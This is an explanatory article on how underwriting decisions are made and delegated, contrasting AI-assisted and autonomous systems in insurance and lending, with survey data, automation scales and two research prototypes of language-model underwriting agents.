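# AI-Assisted and Autonomous Underwriting: Who Decides and Who Is Accountable

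## What is an underwriting decision, and who is allowed to make it?

Underwriting is deciding whether to take on someone else's financial risk, and on what terms. An insurer underwrites when it agrees to pay for a shop's fire damage in return for a premium, and a lender underwrites when it lends money knowing the borrower may not repay. An underwriting decision is the choice to accept an application, decline it, price it, set terms for it, or refer it to someone with more authority. The name comes from an old practice, described in the Risk & Insurance Education Alliance's *Six Steps of the Underwriting Process*, in which each risk-taker signed under the amount of risk they would carry for a given premium.

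The person who gave that signature had made the decision, could explain it, and would pay if the venture failed. Modern insurers and banks divide those roles among employees, departments and outside firms, and software now handles much of the work. In AI-assisted underwriting, a system informs or recommends, and a person with authority makes the final decision. In autonomous underwriting, the system's output becomes final without a person deciding that case. To tell the two apart in practice, it helps to know what an underwriting decision consists of and how firms delegated the authority to make it before AI.

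### One application from start to finish

A hypothetical bakery with eight employees rents a shop in Columbus, Ohio. Its owner asks a broker for a policy covering fire, theft, lost income after a forced closure, and injuries to customers.

The first step is intake, in which the broker sends an application form, a list of equipment and a record of past claims, and someone at the insurer turns them into a case file. In triage, the insurer then decides whether it wants this kind of business, whether the file is complete and who should handle it. It would probably turn down a fireworks shop at this stage.

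The underwriter then gathers outside data, such as the building's age, its construction and the local flood map, and checks the owner's answers against it. If something is missing, she asks for it or sends an inspector.

During risk assessment, the underwriter decides what the facts about an applicant mean for the policy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide *Insurance Underwriters* gives the example of an applicant who reports an earlier bankruptcy. The underwriter has to work out whether the bankruptcy matters for this policy and, if it does, consider how long ago it happened and how the applicant's finances have changed since. A database can supply the date of the bankruptcy, but deciding whether it is relevant to a bakery's fire policy, for example, takes judgement.

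The underwriter then accepts, declines or refers the application. Formally, the next stage is setting the price and terms, which include the premium, the deductible (the part of each loss that the bakery pays itself), any exclusions, and perhaps a condition that the owner replace old wiring within 60 days. In practice the two stages overlap, because a bakery that nobody would accept at $4,000 a year may be acceptable at $6,000 with a larger deductible.

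The last step is binding, which commits the insurer to providing cover. Until then, the insurer can usually change its mind at little cost. Once the cover is bound, the insurer owes the bakery money if the ovens catch fire that night.

A loan passes through the same stages under other names.

| Stage in insurance | Lending equivalent |
|---|---|
| Intake | Taking the loan application |
| Triage | Prequalifying the borrower and choosing a loan programme |
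| Data gathering | Pulling the credit report, verifying income, ordering an appraisal |
| Risk assessment | Judging the borrower's ability to repay and the value of the collateral |
| Accept, decline or refer | Approving, denying, or sending the file to a senior credit officer |
| Pricing and terms | Setting the interest rate, loan amount and conditions |
| Binding | Approving and funding the loan |

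Duke University (2021) lists lenders' criteria as income, credit history, down payment, assets, residency status and documentation, and notes that they have changed little in the American mortgage industry since the early twentieth century. The process for weighing them has changed a great deal since the 1960s, mostly because of information technology.

Neither business has a single right answer for a given file. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide, an insurer pays too many claims if its underwriters take too much risk, and collects too little premium if they approve too few applications. Two competent insurers can disagree about the same bakery because they have different goals.

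### Authority limits and referral

An insurer is supposed to set out its aims in a written underwriting policy. O'Reilly's *Underwriting*, a textbook, starts from this policy, under which the firm may seek a large volume of business at a low margin or a smaller volume at a higher one. The policy sorts classes of business into acceptable, borderline and prohibited, and sets how much insurance the firm will write in the first two.

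An authority limit carries that policy down to an individual desk. It is the written bound on which risks, sums and terms a person or system may accept without referral. Suppose the underwriter handling the bakery holds this one (the numbers are invented):

- Class: shops, offices and food businesses, except those that deep-fry.
- Territory: Ohio and Indiana.
- Sum: at most $1,000,000 of total insured value at any one address.
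- Price: a premium within 10% of the figure in the insurer's rating manual.

All four conditions have to hold. The bakery wants $820,000 of cover for equipment and stock and $250,000 for lost income, a total of $1,070,000. The application meets the conditions on class and territory but exceeds the limit on sum insured by $70,000, so the underwriter must refer it even if she thinks it is a good risk. She can't avoid the limit by writing two policies of $535,000 each, because it applies to the total cover at one address.

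Say the owner then reduces the lost-income cover to $150,000. The total falls to $970,000, and the case is back within her authority. But the broker asks for a premium of $5,200. The manual gives $6,000, and the lowest price she may offer is $5,400. She can offer $5,400 on the spot, but accepting $5,200 would require another referral, this time over price.

A referral goes to someone with a higher limit, perhaps a senior underwriter who can accept $5 million at one address, and then to the chief underwriting officer. Limits rise with experience. The Bureau of Labor Statistics guide describes beginners working under senior underwriters for up to 12 months, starting with basic applications and taking on more complex ones as they learn. An insurer can also grant authority to an outside firm by contract, which is called delegated authority.

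Limits cover only what can be expressed as a number or a list, so an underwriter can stay within every limit and still accept a bakery with dangerous wiring. Firms address this gap with file notes and peer review. A file note records the facts the underwriter relied on, her reasons, the price and any referral, so that someone new to the file could reconstruct the decision a year later. In peer review, a colleague reads a sample of files, sometimes before binding but more often after, and assesses whether the decisions were sound.

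Limits of this kind also apply mostly to acceptances. An underwriter who may not accept a $3 million warehouse can often decline it without asking anyone. The limit exists to protect the insurer's capital, and it doesn't require anyone to review a refusal.

### Machines that decided cases before language models

The oldest of these tools is the credit scorecard, which assigns points to facts about an applicant and compares the total with a cut-off. According to the Federal Reserve's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, lenders had used scoring for several decades in some kinds of consumer credit before it became common in mortgages. Each early scorecard was built for one business. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* explains that a bank's model would not work for a department store because their customers were statistically different. In 1989, the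 scoring company FICO released a "universal" score that any lender could buy.

Accounts differ somewhat on how quickly mortgage lenders adopted credit scores. Marketplace dates the change to 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, decided that every mortgage application would need a FICO score. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* describes a milder change, in which Freddie Mac asked lenders in July 1995 to add scores to their traditional review and to look hardest at applicants who scored badly. The second account is probably more accurate for manual underwriting, and in it human underwriters used the score to see where to look but still made the decision themselves.

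Rules engines automated more of the decision. A rules engine runs a case through a set of if-then instructions and returns a result. CLUES, which the mortgage lender Countrywide rolled out in 1993, was one of the earliest in large-scale use. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that its developers derived the rules by watching expert underwriters work, and that Countrywide wanted to make more loans per employee without changing its lending standards. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter similarly began as an automated copy of the company's manual guidelines.

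Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector was a different sort of system, with rules drawn from statistical analysis of how past loans had performed. Lenders piloted it from early 1994, and Freddie Mac released it publicly in 1995. For most conventional mortgages it returned either "accept" or "caution". A "caution" loan could still qualify, but only after a person had underwritten it. Some lenders ran every application through one of the two systems and had people review only those that failed. That is close to the reverse of the bakery insurer's arrangement, where large acceptances go to a senior person but refusals do not. Lenders couldn't see Loan Prospector's rules, which Freddie Mac kept proprietary.

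Johnson and Tzur-Ilan tested whether it mattered if an automated system copied the old underwriting rules or introduced new ones. Lenders tended to choose a system according to whether they already sold loans to Fannie Mae or to Freddie Mac, which had little to do with their borrowers. They therefore compared early adopters of Loan Prospector with early adopters of Desktop Underwriter in the same ZIP codes. Loan Prospector increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 10%. Where its early adopters' market share was one standard deviation larger, house prices rose an extra 1.8% over three years. The time from application to closing fell by only about four days on average. This is a working paper, and the economists acknowledge that buyers' expectations may account for part of the price effect. Still, the comparison suggests that the change in the decision rule had far larger effects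 than the gain in speed. House prices also moved more closely together in places whose lenders shared an underwriting system.

Automation took some human discretion out of underwriting, but it may also have made the standards less rigid for borrowers. *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the blog Credit Slips, says that any major negative in a file often disqualified the applicant under manual underwriting, and credits the automated systems with more flexible standards.

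Lenders adopted automated underwriting quickly. A paper from Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies, also called *Automated Underwriting*, reports that Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in 1995 and 40,000 applications a day nearly a decade later. The Credit Slips post estimates that by 2002 about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through Loan Prospector, Desktop Underwriter or a lender's own system. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also put the share for 2023 at about two-thirds, but they count only the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac systems.

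In insurance the nearest equivalent is straight-through processing, which takes a case from application to outcome without human involvement. It suits personal lines, which are policies such as car and home cover that insurers sell to individuals in large numbers. Car insurance is slightly less automated than that according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide, in which underwriters "typically rely on automated recommendations" for car policies and do more of their own analysis for workers' compensation. The guide describes the job in the mid-2020s, though straight-through car policies existed before then. The Bureau expects the number of American insurance underwriters to fall from 125,600 in 2025 to 120,800 in 2035, partly because software will make more of the decisions automatically.

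All of these systems needed their facts in structured fields. Software that can read an email with attachments, like the bakery's application, is much newer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it summarise a claims history or draft a letter to a broker. An agent is a language model running in a loop, choosing a step, receiving the result and choosing the next step until the task is done. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out, such as "fetch the flood record for this address" or "bind this policy". Whether the agent may bind a policy is a question of authority, like the million-dollar limit, and there are several levels of permission between never and always.

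### Four meanings of "accountable"

Suppose the insurer declines the bakery because a flood lookup matched the wrong address. Asking who is accountable could mean asking any of four questions, which have different answers.

It could mean who has to explain the decision, which involves identifying the facts and rules that produced it and correcting it if the facts were wrong. An underwriter with a decent file note can do this in a few minutes. A lender that received a "caution" from Loan Prospector in 1995 could report that result, but not the rule that produced it.

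It could mean who is legally liable to the applicant, which determines whether the bakery can obtain a remedy and from whom. If the refusal was merely careless, the bakery may have little or no claim, depending on local law. Its position is much stronger if the real reason was one that the law forbids, such as the owner's race. An insurer can also be liable for a decision that nobody had the authority to make. If the underwriter had bound $1,070,000 of cover without referring it, the insurer would usually still owe the bakery that cover, because the owner could not have known about an internal limit. The breach of that limit would be a matter between the underwriter and her manager.

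Responsibility to the regulator is also separate, and it applies even when no applicant is dissatisfied. A supervisor can ask a licensed insurer how it decides a whole class of cases, including those that went well. Non-state bodies do something similar. At Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, the firms that run underwriting syndicates must meet 13 outcome-based principles, which replaced an earlier set of minimum standards (Lloyd's, 2021).

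It could also mean who bears the loss under a contract. If the insurer accepts the bakery and the bakery burns down, the policy requires the insurer to pay. Other contracts can then shift the loss to someone else. For instance, a mortgage lender that sells a loan typically warrants that the loan met the buyer's standards, and may have to buy it back if it did not.

These four can fall on four different parties. Suppose the insurer accepted the bakery because a vendor's model scored it as safe, and the old wiring then started a fire. The insurer pays the claim. The underwriter has to write the explanation, but only the vendor knows why the score was so good, and the insurer's managers have to answer to the regulator.

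## When does a system stop assisting and start deciding?

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators set common standards, surveyed car, home, life and health insurers on their use of artificial intelligence in several surveys between 2021 and 2025. Car, home and life insurers had to report how much each model influenced decisions. NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* defines the possible answers. "Support" means that a model provides information without suggesting a decision. "Augmentation" means that it suggests an answer to a person, who then decides. "Automation" means "no human intervention on execution". Insurers could also choose "other".

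Support and augmentation are both forms of AI-assisted underwriting. Automation appears to mean autonomous underwriting, though some insurers seem to have interpreted the word differently.

### What insurers told the regulators

*Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023), a presentation by Vermont's insurance commissioner, compares the answers for pricing and underwriting models in the first three surveys. The percentages below are shares of the models that insurers listed.

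| Line | Survey date | Insurers responding | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 38% | 31% | 26% | 5% |
| Home | 2022–23 | 194 | 47% | 14% | 38% | 1% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 48% | 16% | 14% | 22% |

These figures date from before language-model agents were much of a consideration for insurers, but automation was already the most common answer in all three lines. In life insurance it was three times as common as augmentation. NAIC's tables for that survey list 217 entries for underwriting models, 105 of them under automation, though some models probably appear more than once because insurers listed them by use. Insurers kept people much more involved in setting pricing assumptions, where only 5 of 47 entries fell under automation and 24 under augmentation. The presentation labels its 48% as "pricing and underwriting", but the figure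 matches the underwriting tables alone. Including the pricing assumptions would lower it to about 42%.

The 48% is a share of models, not of life insurance applications that a machine decided. NAIC counted a model that handled ten cases a month the same as one that handled ten thousand. Companies that were only planning or exploring a use also answered the questions. The survey left out fixed-point scorecards, even those that decide cases with no person involved.

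The three lines are hard to compare with each other either, because life insurers could count generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique in insurance pricing, while car and home insurers could not. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* that 59 of 193 car insurers were using, planning or exploring AI in underwriting. Only 34 car insurers had a current use, compared with 91 home insurers, according to Gaffney (2023) in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*.

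The health survey, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025, had no underwriting category. NAIC (2025) reported that 84% of the 93 responding health insurers used AI in some capacity. But Humphreys (2025) found in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that none had put an AI model into production for calculating rating factors, the premium adjustments for things like age and location.

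Some of the life insurers' answers also seem inconsistent. NAIC asked separately about models for "automated" approvals and denials and models that feed into "non-automated" ones. Insurers classed 11 of the 54 entries in the automated category as augmentation, meaning that a person made the decision, and 11 of the 38 entries in the non-automated category as automation.

Some of these may be errors, but the definition is also ambiguous, because "execution" could mean running the model or carrying out the decision. A risk score that updates overnight for an underwriter to use in the morning runs without human intervention, even though the underwriter makes the decision. An insurer could in good faith classify that model as automation. To separate assisting from deciding, a definition has to specify what happens to the applicant's case, and "no human intervention on execution" doesn't quite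 do that.

### Scales of automation

Engineers were grading automation long before insurers were asked to. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. At level 1 the computer gives no help. By level 4 it suggests a single course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and the person finds out afterwards, if at all.

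For underwriting, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. A system might prepare a quote for the bakery in Columbus and send it to the underwriter at noon. If she forgets about it, the broker gets nothing at level 5, but at level 6 the system sends the broker the quote at two o'clock. Her screen might look almost the same in both cases. Because the outcome at level 6 becomes final even if she does nothing, the system is autonomous for every case she doesn't reach.

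A single scale is hard to apply to a system that does several jobs at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying that action out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, the bakery's insurer could fully automate the flood lookup, partly automate the risk summary and leave acceptance to a person.

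The framework mostly leaves out the applicant, in this case the bakery's owner. It covers an operator and a machine working on the operator's task, and its criteria for evaluating designs largely concern effects on the operator, such as added workload or complacency. It also has no obvious place for a case that never reaches an operator.

Researchers have also questioned how well these models describe operators. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a critique by Kaber, agreed that the models may not match what operators do in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach and argued that adjusting it could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. The critics have a fair point about underwriting, because a level of automation describes what the underwriter is supposed to do with a recommendation, which may not be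 what she does.

Newer scales deal with agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role left to its user, and the five roles translate fairly easily into underwriting:

1. Operator: the underwriter runs the case and asks the agent for help, for instance to summarise a claims history.
2. Collaborator: she and the agent split the file between them, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.
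3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for her expertise and preferences along the way.
4. Approver: the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off on something consequential.
5. Observer: she can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

Autonomy is a design choice and does not follow automatically from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult someone before every action, and a simple one can have high autonomy on a narrow task. The TrustX framework adopts the autonomy scale to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels.

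Feng and colleagues' framework fits underwriting less well in two places. It defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If an insurer has one agent assign cases to a second agent and sign off on its work, the second agent has an "approver" even though no person has approved anything. The observer level is also narrower than autonomous underwriting, because the user can intervene only by switching the agent off. A car insurer that sells policies automatically and lets staff correct them the next morning does not meet that level, even though drivers are covered before anyone looks at their applications.

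*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing definitions, includes a scale that grades systems by the range of tasks they can do. Its lowest level, "restricted autonomy", is for a system that can conduct a single automated task. A website that only sells car insurance would presumably sit at that level, however many policies it sold without a person involved. The scale may be a sensible way to grade versatility, but it shows very little about how much authority a system has.

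### Two questions in place of one scale

It is clearer to ask how a system works separately from whether its output becomes final without a person deciding that case. An output is final when it takes effect for the applicant, for example when cover is bound, a refusal goes out or a price is offered. A system may use fixed rules, a statistical model or a language-model agent, and the output of any of these can become final with or without a person deciding the case.

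| How the system works | A person makes the outcome final | The output becomes final without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A rules engine checks the bakery against the insurer's limits and marks it "acceptable"; the underwriter then accepts or declines it | A travel insurer's website sells a policy to anyone under 70 who answers "no" to five health questions |
| Statistical model | A mortgage underwriter in 1995 uses a credit score to see which files need a harder look | A card issuer's model scores an application, and the account opens if the score clears a cut-off |
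| Language-model agent | An agent reads the broker's email, fetches the flood record and drafts a recommendation, but has no tool for accepting or declining | An agent does the same work for small shops and then binds the policy itself |

The 1995 example is historical, and the others are invented but realistic.

The travel website isn't agentic, since it doesn't plan steps, call tools or act on the results, but it is fully autonomous, because nobody at the insurer reviews a customer before she is covered. The agent that drafts recommendations for the underwriter is agentic but not autonomous. It may take thirty steps, change its plan when a document is missing and write a better analysis than a junior underwriter would, but it is decision-negative, meaning it has no technical means of making an outcome final.

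Feng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between agency and autonomy. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Their terms don't map exactly onto the table. In their sense, an agent without a binding tool has less agency because it can do fewer things, while an agent that has the tool but must ask before using it has less autonomy. In both cases a person is supposed to make the outcome final, but the second relies on something making the agent ask. Feng and colleagues list one related problem as open, which is how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

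Keeping the questions apart also clarifies what changes when a firm upgrades its software. An insurer that replaces a scorecard with an agent, and has the same underwriter sign off on every case, has moved down the table but stayed in the same column. The agent will make new kinds of error and may give more persuasive explanations, but the underwriter has the same authority as before. If the insurer later gives the agent a tool for binding coverage, it has moved from assisted to autonomous underwriting, even if the agent's analysis stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's maximum autonomy level and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools change. In underwriting, the obvious change to watch for would be the addition of a binding tool.

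A workflow can combine rows of the table. An agent might extract facts from the broker's email and pass them to a rules engine, which issues the policy without anyone seeing the case. The rules determine the result, but it can be wrong if the agent misreads the email.

### Who could have changed the outcome?

Some arrangements are hard to classify as assisting or deciding. In those cases, it helps to ask who could have changed the outcome for this applicant before it took effect. That person must have had the case in front of them, the authority to change the result, and enough time to do so. The manager who approved the rules could have changed the outcome for every bakery in Ohio, but she doesn't count because she never considered this bakery's application.

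The first example is triage. Suppose the insurer receives 300 submissions each week and its underwriters have time to read 180. A model ranks the submissions by expected profit, and the underwriters work down from the top. The bakery ranks 214th, so nobody opens its file before the quote deadline, and the broker goes elsewhere.

The insurer has no record of declining the bakery. Under NAIC's definitions, the model probably counts as support, since it ranked applicants without suggesting what to do with any of them. But no underwriter saw the application, so none could have changed the outcome. The ranking and the number of staff at work determined it. If only 200 submissions had arrived, with the same mix of businesses, the bakery would have ranked about 143rd and someone would have read its application.

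Triage can be a hidden underwriting decision, and the usual controls are likely to miss it. Authority limits rarely cover refusals, and peer reviewers have no decision or file note to read. Triage is assistance only if somebody reads every submission while there is still time to quote. An insurer that can't do this could at least have underwriters read a random sample from the bottom of the list, which would give some of those applicants a chance and show what the ranking misses.

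A default price is harder to classify. The system fills in a premium of $5,750 for the bakery, and the underwriter may change it to anything within 10% of the $6,000 in the rating manual. She overrides about 2% of the default prices. By the test, this is still assisted underwriting, because she had the bakery's file open and could have changed the price.

The 2% override rate doesn't show whether she exercises that power. She may rarely change prices because they are good, or because changing one requires a written justification and leaving it alone requires nothing. Telling these apart takes evidence about how reviewers behave. The classification does change if the insurer locks the price field. The underwriter might then decide whether to accept the bakery while the system sets the bakery's price, which would make the system autonomous for price alone.

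Many firms would rather automate approvals and send every possible refusal to a person. Some mortgage lenders did roughly this in the 1990s. The health insurance survey shows a similar preference in prior authorization, where an insurer approves a treatment in advance. In the market for individual policies, Humphreys counted 52 companies that were using, planning or exploring AI for approvals and only 9 for denials. California put a version of this preference into law in a 2024 act, which Carroll (2025) summarises as barring a health plan's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Cole and colleagues explain that a licensed physician or other qualified professional must make those determinations. These decisions concern treatment for people who already have insurance, but the division of labour would work the same way in underwriting.

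When a system approves applications on its own but leaves refusals to people, whether it assists or decides depends on the applicant. It assists when it refers a bakery to a person who can accept or decline it. It decides when it approves the bakery itself, because nobody could have changed the result. An approval can still be a bad outcome for the owner. The system might approve her at $9,000 a year with theft excluded, and the people who review refusals would never see her case. Human review protects her only if the insurer also sends people the approvals with unusually high prices or harsh terms.

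Referral can hurt the applicant, even though it looks like the absence of a decision and designers often treat it as the safe option for any case the system can't handle. If the bakery's lease requires proof of insurance by Friday and the referral queue takes nine days, a referral on Monday is as bad as a refusal. Even a quicker referral may mean an inspection, more paperwork or a broker who loses patience.

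Referring a case is an underwriting decision, so a system that refers cases on its own is autonomous for that step. It isn't autonomous for the final outcome, provided that someone reviews the referred cases in time. If nobody does, the applications go unread. The system can also fail to refer a case that it should have. With a fixed limit of $1,000,000, a colleague can check for this afterwards in a few seconds. Checking is much harder if an agent has instructions to refer "anything unusual", because the agent then decides the limits of its own authority case by case.

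In the last arrangement, a person approves cases in batches. Each day, a senior underwriter receives a list of 200 recommended acceptances and spends ten minutes on it, or three seconds per case, before pressing "approve all". If her only other option is "reject all", she could have stopped the bakery's application only by stopping the other 199 too. The system is autonomous for each case, even though she decides on the batch. She isn't a human in the loop, because that would require her to act on each case.

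The answer is less clear if she can open any case and remove it from the list. She then has authority over the bakery's application, but she can't exercise that authority over 200 applications in ten minutes. If she opened the bakery's file, she decided that case, but the outcomes for files she never opened took effect without a person deciding, even if the log records her approval. Feng and colleagues describe this problem as "meaningless rubber stamping" at their approver level. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is nearly as risky as one that needs no approval.

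### Can a continuum have a line in it?

A sceptic could object that human involvement varies by degrees, so any cut-off between deciding and rubber-stamping would be arbitrary. An underwriter might spend twenty minutes on the bakery, or five, or forty seconds, with no clear point at which she stops deciding. Worse, firms would design their workflows to fall just on the convenient side of the cut-off.

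The sceptic is right about attention, but firms already set sharp limits on authority over risks that vary by degree. The bakery's underwriter may accept $1,000,000 of cover but not $1,000,001, although the two risks are practically identical. The limit determines who has to sign, even though it doesn't measure how dangerous a bakery is. Software permissions are also all-or-nothing, because a system either can or can't issue a policy without a person acting on that case.

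The sharp lines are easier to find one step at a time, which is where Parasuraman and colleagues' separate functions become useful again. Suppose the bakery's insurer combines several of the arrangements above:

| Step | What the system does | What makes the result final |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Ranks the submission | The ranking itself, if nobody reads the file in time |
| Data gathering | Fetches the flood record and past claims | Nothing yet, since the underwriter can repeat the search |
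| Risk assessment | Drafts a summary and recommends acceptance | Nothing yet, since the underwriter can disagree |
| Accept or decline | Waits for an answer | The underwriter's click on this case |
| Price | Fills in $5,750 | The same click, if she can edit the price |
| Binding | Issues the policy | Happens automatically after the click |

This workflow's level of autonomy cannot be classified as a whole, but each step is fairly easy to classify. Triage is autonomous and acceptance is assisted. Binding involves, in NAIC's phrase, no human intervention on execution, but a person has already decided the case by then, so automating that step takes no authority from her.

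A system with no authority over the outcome can still have a great deal of influence on it, because some of the steps depend on each other. If the agent's summary leaves out the old wiring, the underwriter still has full authority to decline the bakery but sees no reason to. She could have opened the inspection report herself, but whether that counts as being able to change the outcome depends on how easy the report was to find and how many other files she had to finish that afternoon. A firm can therefore know exactly who has authority and still not know how much its system affects the results. Insurance regulators have not exempted systems that only influence decisions.

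## How does an underwriting agent work, and where can a person still stop it?

Two research prototypes published in 2026 differ in whether the AI assists or decides. In one, a language-model agent recommends an outcome and a person must authorise it. In the other, a group of agents accepts or rejects applications and sends a person only those it can't resolve. The researchers tested both on synthetic or curated cases, not on an insurer's live business, but their descriptions are detailed enough to show where a person could step in.

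### An agent that can only recommend

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a decision-negative system for commercial insurance. Suppose the bakery in Columbus applied to an insurer that used it.

The software first collects the application, any inspection report, the financial statements and the insurer's own records. It then searches the underwriting manual for relevant passages. It represents each passage as a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the application. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the model use the insurer's actual rule on old wiring, for example, without having to rely on whatever its training data contained.

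The primary agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then drafts a recommendation by working step by step through the risk factors, the guidelines and a preliminary premium. It can call tools to query a database or check a location, but these tools are all read-only. For example, the agent can fetch the bakery's flood record, but it can't alter the record or issue a policy.

A second agent, the critic, runs on the same model and reads the draft. Its prompt is to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, check every stated fact against the application, and test the recommendation against at least one hypothetical scenario. It returns a numbered list of problems and a verdict of "approved" or "requires revision". The primary agent then revises its draft. Roy and Singh allow only one round of review and revision, as a compromise between thoroughness and speed.

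One of their examples resembles the bakery's wiring problem. A 15-unit apartment building from 1970 had a good claims record, but its inspection report mentioned the original wiring. The agent's first draft recommended binding the policy with a premium discount, without requiring a wiring update. The critic flagged the omission and cited the guideline on electrical systems in older buildings. The revised draft made the discount conditional on an electrical update within a year, and a human underwriter independently reached the same decision.

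The underwriter sees the final recommendation and the evidence for it, and can ask the agent questions in a chat window. The software records an outcome only after she accepts, modifies or overrides the recommendation. If the agent is too uncertain, the case goes straight to her.

The agent's output must have three fields: a recommendation (bind, decline or refer), the supporting facts with their sources, and flags for anything unresolved. No field holds an instruction to carry out the recommendation. However, the agent can still recommend "bind", so the format alone doesn't stop it from deciding. If a programmer connected the recommendation field to the insurer's policy system, that system would issue a policy whenever the agent recommended "bind", with no change to the prompt or the format. The agent is decision-negative because no software acts on a "bind" recommendation until a person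 has authorised it.

### What the critic changed

Roy and Singh ran the agent on 500 cases, with and without the critic, and compared its recommendations with the decisions of experienced underwriters.

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the experts' | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risks wrongly bound | 18 | 5 |
| Boundary violations | 3 | 0 |
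| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

An unsupported claim is a statement with no basis in the file, such as saying that a building has a monitored alarm when the application never mentions one. With the critic in place, the remaining unsupported claims were all minor. The "wrongly bound" risks are cases where the agent recommended binding but the experts would not have. The agent could not bind any of them itself. Wrongly refused risks also fell, from 2% of cases to 1%.

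The critic helped most on complex cases, raising accuracy from 85% to 93%, compared with 98% to 99% on simple ones. The extra step cost about $0.26 per case, very little compared with the cost of an underwriter's time.

The human baseline in this test is 100% by definition, because the answer key consists of the experts' own decisions. The result therefore doesn't show that human underwriters make no mistakes, or that the agent is four points worse than a typical underwriter. To compare the agent with typical underwriters, the researchers would need to give the same files to underwriters who didn't help write the key. Competent underwriters can disagree about a file, so some of the agent's errors may have been defensible decisions.

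The 96% also depends on the mix of cases. Roy and Singh set the mix in their sample at 100 simple, 250 medium and 150 complex cases. With the critic, the agent was 99% accurate on simple cases, 97% on medium ones and 93% on complex ones. If those rates held for an insurer whose business was 70% simple, 25% medium and 5% complex, its accuracy would be about 98%. An insurer that handled only complex cases would get 93%.

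The cases are from a dataset built by Snorkel AI, which makes data for training and testing AI models. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same material. The applicants and the insurer are fictional, and professional underwriters reviewed the material for realism. The six types of task include finding a company's industry code, checking whether the insurer wants that kind of business, and suggesting deductibles. None of them is a final decision to bind or decline.

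Roy and Singh report that underwriters agreed on a reference decision for each case, so those decisions were presumably added to Snorkel's answers. The counts of 18 and 5 wrongly bound risks depend entirely on these reference decisions. Some of the reported percentages don't give whole numbers of cases (11.3% of 500 is 56.5), perhaps because the denominator was different. An independent replication would be useful.

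Even if the figures are right, the critic leaves a fair number of problems in place. It caught 87% of the genuine issues in the drafts, and the agent corrected 91% of the issues the critic flagged, which suggests that about 79% were both caught and fixed. Because both agents use the same model, they are likely to miss some of the same things. In one case, both missed that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule.

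### A pipeline that accepts and rejects

Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, built a pipeline of three agents for business owner policies, which are insurance packages for small firms like the bakery. The pipeline can accept an application, reject it or refer it to a person.

The first agent compares the application with the insurer's guidebook. It accepts clear matches, rejects direct violations and passes anything unclear to the second agent, which tries to work out what is missing. The second agent searches the guidebook again for a missing rule, or outside data such as property records for a missing fact about the business. If it can't find the fact, the pipeline refers the case. The third agent handles cases that require a calculation or a combination of several facts, and sends its reasoning back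 to the first agent for a final evaluation. If the software can't read an agent's answer, it refers the case by default.

Real underwriting files are confidential, so Richardson and colleagues created synthetic ones. A language model wrote a 143-page guidebook covering 127 types of business, with 16 requirements for every applicant and six more for each type. The researchers then generated 635 applications, one for each type of business in each of five scenarios. Human reviewers checked the applications and the expected answers.

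One scenario requires several steps. In one example, a shop leases 12,000 square feet and uses the front half for specialty groceries. The guidebook accepts a specialty grocery only if the grocery portion occupies less than 5,000 square feet. This shop's grocery portion is 6,000 square feet, so the pipeline should reject the application. A system that compared the full 12,000 square feet with the limit would also reject it, but would wrongly reject a shop of the same size that used only a third of its space, or 4,000 square feet, for groceries.

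The researchers compared the pipeline with two simpler systems. One was a single model that decided in one pass, and the other was the same kind of model with relevant guidebook passages added to its prompt. The table gives each system's accuracy using OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Scenario (127 applications each) | Single model | Model with retrieval | Three-agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
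| One explicit violation | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
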